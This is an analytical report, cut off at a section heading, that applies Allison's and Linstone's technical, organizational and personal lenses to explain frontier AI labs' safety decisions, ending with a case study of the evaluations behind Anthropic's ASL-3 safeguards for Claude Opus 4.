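# Explaining the safety decisions of frontier AI labs: technical, organizational and personal lenses

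## The three lenses and the decisions they are used to explain

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies decide when to release a model, how to staff their safety work and when to change their own safety rules. Outsiders usually see the decisions but not the deliberation behind them, and they explain them in different ways. *Multiple Perspectives* (Linstone, *Systems Practice*, 1989) distinguishes three ways of looking at any decision: as the result of technical analysis, as the product of an organization, and as the act of particular people. Each works like a lens, bringing some facts about the decision into focus and leaving others blurred.

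According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Through the technical lens, the tests were inconclusive, so staff estimated how much the safeguards would reduce the risk and concluded that releasing with them was better than releasing without them or delaying. Through the organizational lens, the company already had a launch date, a team that had built the safeguards and a procedure for inconclusive results, so it followed the procedure and kept to the date. Through the personal lens, the chief executive wanted to release the model, and a safety lead whom the executive trusted agreed on the condition that the safeguards were added.

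Only the tests, the doubt and the safeguards are on record. The three explanations are hypothetical, and more than one could be true of the same company. Nobody appears to have published an application of Linstone's framework to AI labs, so any interpretation of a lab's conduct based on it is an inference and has to be kept separate from the documented facts.

### Frontier labs and their safety frameworks

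Since 2023, a number of labs have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed a voluntary commitment to publish one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that can act on their own.

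The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The level of capability that triggers the promise is called the capability threshold. For instance, a lab might promise to tighten its security, restrict access to a model and monitor its use in real time if the model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon. The lab usually tests what the model can do first, then applies the safeguards that the results require, and then analyzes the remaining risk. Some labs write up this last step as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

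The "then" part differs a good deal from lab to lab. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's framework had two levels. At "High", the company had to have safeguards and security controls, and at "Critical" it had to halt further development until those met a stricter standard. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company had not yet defined level four or above. Meta could not release a model at its "High" level and had to stop development at "Critical". xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. NVIDIA required approval from a business unit leader for a model with the second-highest risk score and from an independent committee for one with the highest.

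Labs report their findings in a system card, also called a model card, which is usually published when the model is released. It describes how the lab trained and tested the model, what the tests found and what limitations the model has. Outsiders who want to know why a lab released a model normally start there, although the lab chooses most of what goes into it.

Outside checks on labs' safety decisions were limited in early 2026. California had passed SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents, and the European Union had a code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. But Bengio and colleagues found no standardized external audit of whether labs follow their frameworks, and no established way to check, before a release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies largely made that judgment themselves,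 so explaining it requires looking at how they make decisions internally.

### Allison's three models of the Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison had faced a similar problem with governments. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) gives three explanations of why the United States chose to blockade Cuba in 1962. On October 14 of that year, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, known as the ExCom, who spent most of the following week comparing responses. On October 22, Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and the Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles.

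Most people answer such questions with what Allison called the rational policy model, now better known as the rational actor model. It treats a nation as one decision maker with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. The nation picks the option whose consequences it ranks highest. An analyst who uses the model reasons backward from an action, concluding that the nation must have had a goal that the action served best.

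The ExCom considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than talk and less abrupt than an attack. Any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was unquestionably superior. The blockade also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who could avoid a fight by keeping his ships away. The rational actor model explains this choice better than it explains any other feature of the crisis. The Navy's routines and rivalries in Washington cannot explain why the response gave Khrushchev time and room to retreat.

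The organizational process model instead treats government as a loose alliance of large organizations, each of which handles its own part of a problem by standard operating procedures. Government actions that look like choices from outside are therefore mostly the output of these procedures. Leaders can disturb the organizations beneath them but cannot control them closely, and the best explanation of what an organization does at time *t* is what it was doing at time *t* − 1.

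Allison used this model to explain a ten-day delay in a U-2 flight over Cuba. On October 4 the committee that approved U-2 flights decided to send a plane over the western part of the island, where several pieces of evidence pointed to missiles. The successful flight took place on October 14. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky means such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA fought over whose pilots should fly. In the end Air Force pilots trained to fly the CIA's planes. A single rational actor that suspected nuclear missiles so close to its coast would have had little reason to wait. Allison thought the delay nearly inevitable, because many jobs fall between organizations' jurisdictions and vigorous organizations try to expand theirs.

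Organizations also shaped the options that the ExCom compared. Most of its members, including Kennedy, at first favored a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force had instead prepared a plan for heavy bombing, with as many as 500 sorties, and its tactical commander told Kennedy that he could not promise more than 90 percent success from a surgical strike. That judgment was not based on careful study. Air Force planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would hit them. In the second week of the crisis, when the blockade was already in place, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days. So even the weighing of alternatives, the part of the story that best fits the rational actor model, depended partly on an estimate produced by military routine.

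In the governmental politics model, called bureaucratic politics in the 1968 paper, a decision is the outcome of bargaining among officials who share power and disagree about what to do. Their views are shaped by their posts, as in the saying Allison quotes, "where you stand depends on where you sit", and by their personalities, past commitments and debts to one another.

This model makes sense of the government's public statements in the weeks before the discovery. On October 3 the CIA gave western Cuba the highest priority for aerial reconnaissance. The same day, Under Secretary of State George Ball assured a congressional committee that the Soviet equipment in Cuba was basically defensive. On October 14, while the U-2 was photographing Cuba, Kennedy's assistant McGeorge Bundy said on television that there was no present evidence of an offensive capability. Kennedy had been vulnerable on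 Cuba since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, and the Republicans had announced that the island would be the dominant issue of the 1962 congressional campaign. The administration had responded with a campaign of denial. Slow reporting by the intelligence services may explain part of the gap between what the CIA suspected and what officials said in public, but it does not explain why the White House chose to stake its credibility on these denials.

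Allison compared the three models to the guesses of someone who can see the moves in a chess game but not the players. The observer would naturally guess that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or several players might share the pieces and bargain over every move, so that one gives up a knight to improve the position of his own rook. Someone who follows an AI lab through its releases, system cards and framework revisions is in a similar position to this observer.

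Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became a standard work on government decision making. But in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) concluded that the models need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found conceptual problems still unresolved in the book's 1999 edition.

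### Linstone's technical, organizational and personal perspectives

Harold Linstone's background was in systems analysis, a method that engineers developed in the late 1940s to design telephone and radar systems. A systems analyst reduces a real situation to a model with a few variables and searches for the best solution. Governments and companies later applied the method to defense budgets, cities and corporate strategy, but it worked less well there. By the 1970s critics were arguing that it could not handle problems in which people disagree about what they want.

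Linstone worked in industry from 1947 to 1970 and watched how top executives made decisions. He wrote that this experience was his first clue to a remedy and that Allison's book was the second. Starting in 1977, he developed the idea in a graduate seminar at the University of Washington and then in a grant proposal to the National Science Foundation. In the abstract of a 1985 article in the journal *Interfaces*, also called *Multiple Perspectives*, he credited Allison with the original suggestion. In *The Multiple Perspective Approach*, he also names *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), by the philosopher C. West Churchman, as a basis for the idea.

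In one of his illustrations, an executive must decide whether to enter a new line of business. The technical staff supplies a cost-benefit analysis with an "optimal" alternative. The executive also asks the department heads whether they would support the move or fight it, and tries the idea out on an old friend over a weekend round of golf. The executive then decides without a formula for weighing the analysis against the department heads' positions, the friend's reaction or a lifetime's intuition.

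The 1989 article sets out the differences between the perspectives in a long table, of which these are the most useful rows:

| | Technical | Organizational | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Problem solving, a product | Action, stability, a process | Power, influence, prestige |
| Mode of inquiry | Modeling, data, analysis | Consensus and adversarial argument | Intuition, learning, experience |
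| Planning horizon | Far | Intermediate | Short, with important exceptions |
| Typical behavior | Seeks the best solution, quantifies, makes trade-offs | Takes the first acceptable solution, follows standard procedures, changes in small steps, compromises and bargains | Copes with only a few alternatives, fears change, leads or follows; a few people show creativity and vision |

Any one situation has several organizational and several personal perspectives, one for each department and each influential individual. Linstone warned that the organization chart is a poor guide to which individuals matter, because some of those who shape a decision do not appear on it. He also held that nobody can prove that a given set of perspectives is the right one. He compared the decision maker to a jury that has to reach a verdict even though the witnesses contradict each other.

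For this report, the most useful difference between the perspectives is how they treat risk. An analyst with a technical perspective calculates probabilities and expected losses and builds in safety margins. The organizational perspective focuses on whether a precaution fits existing procedures, what it costs, who will take the blame and whether it threatens a product line. Linstone also lists inertia and ignored warnings under this perspective. The personal perspective covers individuals' fears, their stake in their jobs and their wish for their peers' respect.

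Linstone and a co-author applied the three perspectives to the leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. They used technical analysis to sort the causes of the accident. The organizational perspective drew attention to the company's poor sharing of information about the chemical's toxicity and to its initial stonewalling. The personal perspective brought in a manager whom a fault tree of the Union Carbide plant would have left out. He was a former brigadier in the Indian army who ran a neighboring plant, and that plant suffered no losses because he evacuated the workers as soon as someone detected the leak.

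### Where the two schemes part

Allison's rational actor model roughly matches Linstone's technical perspective, and his organizational process model roughly matches the organizational one, but his governmental politics model does not match the personal perspective. Allison groups bargaining with personality, which he calls the "hard core" of bureaucratic politics. Linstone separates them, listing "compromise and bargaining" in his table under the organizational perspective and treating power, influence and prestige as what individuals pursue.

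Suppose a lab's product and safety teams settle on a release date halfway between the dates that each wanted. Allison would call this governmental politics. Linstone would call it organizational, because the heads of the two teams argued as their posts required and other people in those posts would probably have done the same. The personal lens applies where a different person in the same post would have acted differently. Linstone gives the example of three successive heads of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the American Northwest, who faced a forecast shortage of electricity. The first saw it as a technical problem, the second as a political problem and the third as a business problem. These differences are hard to explain by the post, since all three held it.

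The match between the rational actor and the technical perspective is also loose. Linstone's technical perspective uses the methods of engineers and economists, who work with data and models to find an optimum. Allison's rational actor is a strategist who watches an opponent. A lab that releases a model because its tests found no problems fits Linstone's description, while a lab that releases one because a competitor is about to do so fits Allison's. In both cases the lab reasons its way to the best option, so both belong under the technical lens. But the second kind deserves its own name, strategic calculation, because it doesn't require a safety test.

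Linstone also had a different purpose from Allison, who set out to explain decisions that governments had already made. Linstone wrote for practitioners who had a decision ahead of them and needed to consult more than their models. Using his perspectives to explain the past conduct of AI labs therefore applies them to Allison's purpose.

### Planning, decision and implementation

Linstone divided the handling of a problem into finding possible paths, deciding among them and implementing the decision. He argued that technical analysis contributes most to the first and least to the last. He later stated as a rule that the technical perspective usually dominates planning, and the organizational and personal perspectives dominate decision and implementation. His reason is that implementation depends above all on people, whom the technical analyst has mostly left out of the model.

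He supports the rule with cases and with what executives told interviewers. A study of 25 large American corporations found that skilled executives did not rely primarily on formal planning and kept gathering opinions from people they trusted. Opposing sides in policy disputes had used forecasts of American oil reserves against each other since 1908, when industry and conservationists each cited the same government estimate to confirm the position they already held. Such evidence shows that the pattern occurs but not how often, and Linstone did not expect the approach to be scientifically validated.

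If the rule holds for AI labs, they draft their safety commitments in technical terms but carry them out, or drop them, for other reasons. This could happen with an if-then commitment. The people who draft it understand capabilities, tests and safeguards, and they write about those things. If a model's test result is later ambiguous, somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The text often leaves room for judgment because, as Bengio and colleagues note, safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. The safeguards also make demands that the commitment hardly mentions. They take engineers, computing power and weeks in the schedule, all of which other units in the company want too, and a senior person may have to hold back a product for them.

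The record on AI companies is short and mixed. An earlier study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. The rule would lead one to expect this, although some commitments may simply have been harder to meet than others. In 2025, by contrast, several labs that could not show a new model was safe released it with added safeguards as a precaution, much as their frameworks provided. In those cases the frameworks' technical wording does seem to have shaped what the labs did. But the organizational lens also predicts that a company will follow its written procedure, and the two explanations make different predictions only when the test results favor one decision and the routine favors another.

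## What each lens predicts, and how a prediction can fail

An observer can test which lens best explains a lab's conduct by writing down what each one predicts before a decision and comparing those predictions with what the lab does. Allison treated prediction as the converse of explanation. If certain circumstances explain why a lab delayed a model, then someone who knew about them beforehand should have expected the delay. The predictions below are inferences from the work of Allison and Linstone.

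### Predictions about releases, staffing and policy

To predict a decision with the technical lens, an analyst needs the results of the model's safety tests, the capability thresholds in the lab's framework and some estimate of how well the safeguards work. Outsiders rarely have the test results in advance, but they can make a conditional prediction, for example that the lab will delay the model if the model crosses a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready. They can write the prediction down months ahead and check it when the system card comes out.

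The organizational lens requires past release dates, announced launch events, budgets, headcounts, reporting lines and written procedures. Some of this is public, and job advertisements and staff profiles help fill the gaps. The personal lens requires knowing who has the authority to decide, what that person has said or written on the subject, and what they stand to gain or lose. Only statements from before the decision count, since people also explain their own choices with hindsight.

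| Decision | Technical lens | Organizational lens | Personal lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The date and the safeguards depend on the test results | The lab keeps to its usual interval and fits the testing into the time available | The timing depends on who has the final say and changes when that person is replaced |
| Staffing of safety work | Staff and computing power grow as tests reveal more dangerous capabilities | Each team gets about the same share as last year, minus whatever a launch requires | A team's resources depend on its head's standing with the chief executive |
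| Change of policy | The lab revises its framework after new evidence about risks or safeguards | The lab makes small edits at scheduled reviews and adapts the text to what its teams already do | The revision follows a change of leader, or a leader's change of mind |

It counts against the technical lens if a lab releases its models on the planned date whatever the tests find, or launches before the testers have finished. It counts against the organizational lens if a lab holds a model back for weeks over a worrying result that none of its procedures covers. The personal lens fails if a new chief executive with very different published views releases models just as the old one did.

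On staffing, if the share of safety staff fell while the lab's models crossed one threshold after another, that would count against the technical lens. A sudden doubling of the safety team outside the budget round would count against the organizational lens. If a team kept its people and computing power after the senior leader who backed it had left, that would count against the personal lens.

Policy changes are harder to judge, because the technical lens allows a lab to loosen its framework as well as tighten it, for example if it learns that a risk is smaller than it feared. But the change has to follow new evidence, and it would be suspicious if the evidence always supported whatever change would allow the next release. An abrupt reversal between scheduled reviews counts against the organizational lens. A revision counts against the personal lens if it contradicts the known views of the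 people who approved it and nothing suggests that they changed their minds.

### Are the lenses too flexible?

Allison conceded that an imaginative analyst can always construct some rationale for what a government did. An analyst can do the same for a lab by picking a goal that fits whatever the lab did. If it releases a model, the analyst can say the benefits outweighed the risks, and if it delays, that it was protecting its reputation.

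One of Allison's own propositions partly solves this problem. It holds that a rational actor is less likely to choose an option when its drawbacks increase, and an analyst can apply it without knowing exactly what the lab wants. If tests find more risk in a new model than in the previous one, and nothing else has changed, a delay or stronger safeguards should become more likely. Weaker safeguards in response to worse results would be hard to explain with the technical lens.

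Bendor and Hammond found it hard to tell what Allison's models assume, and many of his propositions don't follow from the assumptions he does state. A false proposition therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. They also thought the rational actor model was too simple for a fair test, because it has a single decision maker who chooses once with complete information, and it ignores uncertainty and the reactions of rivals. The governmental politics model, by contrast, includes so many factors that almost no outcome could contradict it.

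A fair version of the technical lens therefore has to allow for inconclusive tests. A lab that can't tell whether a model is dangerous is still deciding by analysis if it weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of being wrong. The personal lens, by contrast, has to become narrower, because "personality mattered" is not a prediction. One example of a prediction is that an executive who has overruled the safety team twice will do so again.

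Bendor and Hammond also disputed the idea that organizations are predictable because they follow simple rules. Judges follow legal rules, but someone who knows all of them may still be unable to predict a judgment because several precedents could apply. Bendor and Hammond suggested the stricter test of asking whether anyone could have predicted which rule the organization would use. A lab may have one procedure for keeping a launch on schedule and another for referring ambiguous test results to senior managers. An analyst can attribute either choice to routine afterwards, so to test the explanation, the analyst has to name the procedure in advance.

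Not every internal dispute supports the organizational lens. Bendor and Hammond distinguish disagreements about goals from disagreements about beliefs. The heads of a lab's safety and product teams may both want a safe release and still disagree about what a test result means. In that case, they may argue about the evidence without bargaining.

### Do organizational explanations excuse leaders?

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) attacks Allison's approach on moral as well as factual grounds. It argues that if the machinery of government produces policy by itself, voters have no reason to punish the officials in charge of it. Krasner complained that such accounts blamed the failure of the Vietnam War on that machinery and not on Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The chief executive of a lab could similarly blame a hasty release on the launch process.

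But an explanation can suit someone and still be true, and a leader who could have changed a routine but left it alone is still responsible for the result. The factual part of the objection is more useful for prediction. Krasner pointed out that a president appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear and can dismiss people who disagree, so departments make policy on their own only where the president isn't paying attention. Krasner also thought that routines cannot explain sharp breaks with the past, such as President Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

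Krasner also reexamined Allison's explanation for the ten-day delay of the U-2 flight over western Cuba, which Allison had blamed mainly on the rivalry between the Air Force and the CIA. A plane attempted the flight on October 9 but turned back with engine failure, and then the weather was bad, so the rivalry can account for only about five of the ten days. Officials also didn't always argue as their posts would suggest. For example, the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, at first favored diplomacy.

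Krasner found Allison more convincing on how officials carried out the blockade. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull its line of ships in from 800 to 500 miles to give Khrushchev more time. The Navy apparently failed to do so promptly, even though Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time.

Krasner's view suggests that, in AI labs, routine should explain more about how decisions are carried out, and about matters the chief executive leaves to others, than about choices the chief executive follows closely. If routine explained those choices equally well, that would be evidence against his view.

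### Does it make sense to ask which lens predicts best?

Linstone's objection would rule out comparing the lenses by their predictions. He held that experiments and validation work only within a perspective, and that nobody can derive the proper weights for combining several. His table of the three perspectives lists the need for validation as a characteristic of the technical one, so anyone who scores all three lenses by their predictions is judging them by the technical lens's standards.

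Comparing the lenses' forecasts still makes sense, because an engineer, a department head and an old friend of the chief executive can all check whether a lab released a model by June 30. We can count whose forecasts came true without assigning any weights. But the count cannot prove that the most successful lens gives the correct picture of the lab, because a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons. The most successful lens for releases may also differ from the one for staffing, in which case there is no single best lens.

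Linstone's own article relies on comparisons of this kind, citing William Ascher's review of past forecasts of population, energy and the economy. Ascher found that a forecast's accuracy depended mainly on its core assumptions, and much less on the sophistication of the forecasting model. Linstone recommends using multiple perspectives to expose such assumptions. That is a good reason to use them, but only if forecasts can be checked against outcomes.

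He also wrote that nobody can predict a decision maker's mental process. That is probably true, but a forecast of what a lab will do doesn't have to include what its chief executive will think. A successful forecast based on the personal lens would show that an executive's known views are a good guide to the lab's behavior, but not how the executive reached the decision.

### Where competition belongs

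Labs often face the prospect that a competitor will release a better model first. This pressure can affect a decision in technical, organizational or personal ways, so it doesn't need a fourth lens. In *Defining Perspectives*, Jenkins (2002) proposed an extension of Linstone's method that separates what an analyst looks at from how the analyst looks at it. A race between labs is something to look at, and each lens shows a different way it could affect a release.

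Under strategic calculation, the lab treats its rival's release as a move in a game and works out the best reply. Jenkins notes that Linstone placed game theory under the technical perspective. Bendor and Hammond use the prisoner's dilemma to show that rational players can end up with a result none of them wanted. Suppose two labs would both rather spend another month testing than both rush. Each does best if it launches while the other waits, and worst if it waits while the other launches. Each lab then gains by launching early whatever the other does, so both do, although both would have preferred that neither did. An observer who concluded from the two hasty releases that the labs didn't care about testing would be wrong.

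Strategic calculation doesn't always produce a clear forecast. In the game of chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The theory allows either player to back down, so a forecaster would need to know more about two labs in this position, such as which has already publicly committed to a date.

Competition can also work through the organization. A lab might set revenue targets with its rivals' products in mind, promise customers a new model by autumn, and make the product team's budget depend on delivering it. The pressure then continues even if nobody is thinking about the rivals. The organizational lens fits this case best because the people involved are working to meet their targets.

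Finally, a chief executive may believe that it matters which lab wins, for instance because they think their own would handle a very powerful model more responsibly than the others. This belief belongs under the personal lens if another person in the same job would not share it. A leader who holds it might slow down for a rival they trust and speed up against one they don't, even if both are equally close behind.

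The three versions are easiest to tell apart when the competition suddenly changes. Suppose a rival announces that its next model will be three months late. A lab that had been rushing only because of that rival now has time for more tests, and strategic calculation implies that it will use at least some of that time. If sales targets set the schedule, the lab will probably keep its date until the next planning round. If the chief executive's beliefs were the cause, the response should depend on which rival is late and should change under a new chief executive. The personal lens also gains support when companies with similar finances and rivals behave differently and their leaders had publicly disagreed about the race beforehand.

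A company's statement that competitors forced its decision is weak evidence, because all three versions could lead to it. The statement also shifts responsibility away from the people who made the decision. As Krasner wrote of politicians, leaders may prefer to be seen as "ineffectual rather than evil". Without evidence that distinguishes the three versions, one can say only that the lab was under competitive pressure.

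### Two safeguards against hindsight

It is much easier to explain a decision once the outcome is known, as one of Allison's examples shows. In the mid-1950s, American analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union would rapidly build large numbers of long-range bombers, but it didn't. Allison argued that attention to organizations would have produced a more cautious forecast, because the Soviet air force was weak within the military and the bombers would have required a major shift in budgets. He may have been right, but he made the argument more than a decade later, when he knew how many bombers the Soviet Union had built.

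The first safeguard is to use only information that was available before the decision. The analyst sets a cutoff date, lists the documents from before that date, and writes down the prediction, its deadline and what would count as failure. This works much better for future decisions than for past ones, where it gives only partial protection because the analyst usually remembers what happened and may choose documents to fit.

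In August 1968, Allison also used the three models to forecast when North Vietnam would surrender. The rational model implied that it would do so once the costs of the war exceeded the benefits, and that American bombing made this more likely. The other two models implied a later surrender, and the political one tied it to a shift of power within the leadership in Hanoi. All three forecasts were wrong because they assumed that North Vietnam would surrender. It never did, and its army captured Saigon in 1975.

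His remarks on missile defense proved more accurate. Allison thought the United States and the Soviet Union were much less likely to ban the deployment of antimissile systems than many analysts expected, because a ban would have meant virtually dismantling the Soviet organization that ran the program. He added that an agreement would be easier to reach if it left the main players' sources of power largely intact. The treaty the two countries signed in 1972 limited each to two sites and did not ban the systems outright. That fits his forecast fairly well, although one case is limited evidence.

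The second safeguard is to compare each lens's predictions with a naive forecast that requires no theory. For releases, the naive forecast is that the lab ships on the date it has announced or, if it hasn't announced one, after its usual interval. For staffing, it is that the safety team keeps its current share of the company's staff, and for policy, that the framework stays the same.

Improving on the naive forecast is hardest with the organizational lens, which often leads to the same prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab ships 18 of 20 models on schedule. The naive forecast that every model will ship on time is right 90 percent of the time. An analyst who studies the lab's launch routines and makes the same prediction is also right 90 percent of the time, so the study hasn't improved accuracy. To do better, the analyst has to predict which two models will be late, perhaps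 because a required review has no staff to carry it out.

The naive forecast is often hard to beat, but it can fail badly when conditions change. Linstone describes how utilities in the American Northwest assumed until the late 1970s that demand for electricity would grow by 5 percent a year, as it had during the regional boom. The decision to build five nuclear power plants was based on such forecasts. When the forecasts changed, the construction program couldn't adapt without enormous losses. A lens that is no better than the naive forecast in ordinary years could still be valuable if it predicted a break like that in advance, but its false alarms have to count against it.

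### A worked example

In this invented example, a lab has announced that it will launch a model on June 1. In early May, an outside tester reports that the model may have crossed a capability threshold and recommends six more weeks of tests. An observer considers whether the lab's release decisions depend mainly on test results (the technical lens) or mainly on the schedule (the organizational lens).

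Based on the lab's earlier releases, the observer gives the technical lens a 60 percent chance of being right and the alternative 40 percent, so the prior odds are 3 to 2, or 1.5. Before June 1, the observer also writes down the chance of an on-time launch without the extra tests under each lens, which is 20 percent if the decision depends on test results and 80 percent if it depends on the schedule.

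The lab launches on June 1 without the extra tests. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this observation under the technical lens divided by its probability under the organizational lens, which is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 percent. The observer started out favoring the technical lens and now thinks the organizational lens more likely, at about 73 percent.

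Without the tester's warning, the same launch would have been very weak evidence. If all the tests had gone well, an on-time release might have had a probability of 90 percent under the technical lens and 95 percent under the organizational lens. The likelihood ratio would have been about 0.95, lowering the probability of the technical lens only from 60 to 59 percent. A long record of on-time launches after clean tests therefore does little to distinguish the two lenses.

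The calculation also shows the problem with a rational account that fits every action. After the launch, a defender of the technical lens might say that the lab had probably judged the tester's warning to be mistaken, so the launch was 80 percent likely under this lens too. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the launch would not favor either lens. But this version of the lens leaves a combined probability of only 20 percent for all other outcomes, so the defender would have had to accept a delay as evidence against it. The launch and the delay can't both be probable, so the observer has to write down the percentages before June 1.

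The result depends on the assumption that one of the two lenses is right. If the chief executive had personally decided to ignore the warning, the comparison would favor the organizational lens only because it was the better of two wrong explanations. The observer should also count the launch only once. The release, the press statement and the chief executive's interview that day all come from the same decision, and multiplying the odds by a separate ratio for each would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

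## How test results enter a release decision

The people who decide whether to release a model must weigh many test results, which often conflict. One of the best-documented cases is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on May 22, 2025. It was the first model the company protected with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These are meant mainly to stop people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

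### From the first test to the signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the procedure that applied to Opus 4. Full testing began when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one. That meant either a performance gain equivalent to using at least four times as much training compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order full tests at any time.

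The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes two kinds of test. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that fails it is unlikely to be dangerous. A rule-in test is harder and can show that a model has crossed the threshold, usually by measuring how much it helps human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Staff chose to test snapshots from several points in training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and reported all their scores.

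Staff then had to compare the scores with a capability threshold defined in words rather than as a score. The CBRN-3 threshold, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons. Someone had to decide which tests could serve as proxies for "significantly help" and which scores were worrying. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the policy that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

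The Frontier Red Team ran the tests and summarized them in a Capability Report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticized. Both teams' work went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. According to AI Productivity, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. Before a release, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company accountable. The policy didn't require approval from either.

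If the model needed ASL-3, staff wrote a second report arguing that the safeguards met the standard, and the same two executives ruled on it. They also had to use judgment here, because the safeguards had to withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse but the policy set no pass mark for the simulated attacks.

Staff also had to confirm that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The 2025 policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests the company had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

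The most important rule for Opus 4 was that if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

### Why Anthropic acted without proof

Anthropic's main rule-in test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Anthropic calculated each model's "uplift" by dividing its group's average by the control group's.

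| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant additional risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions answered better than experts | Worrying from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

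Opus 4's uplift was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it close enough that ASL-3 couldn't be ruled out. This was reasonable given how imprecise the trial was. The margin of error was 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's marks.

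The upper mark is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* noted that five times the control group's score would be 125 percent. Anthropic's alternative mark, a gain of 80 percentage points, would have required a score of 105 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, no model could have reached either mark in this trial.

The other tests were inconclusive. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task but not on the other, and it beat experts on slightly fewer knowledge questions than older Claude models had. Sonnet 4 fell between the two marks on both virology tasks, which called for more evaluation, and Anthropic judged that it could stay at ASL-2, the existing level of safeguards. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1 percent on a separate multiple-choice virology test, and Anthropic had also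 released that model under ASL-2, so one high score was not enough to trigger ASL-3.

Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors. Their task was to write an assessment, so this test had no numerical mark.

Anthropic decided on the safeguards before it had all these results. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with use. It also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards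 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare early. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Kaplan as saying shortly before the launch, "We really don't want to impact customers." A company that has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards can lose customers if the safeguards are late.

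Epoch AI thought the published tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still found the activation of the safeguards "largely justified", because the tests did not rule this out either. The policy required safeguards in that situation.

### What the safeguards required of different teams

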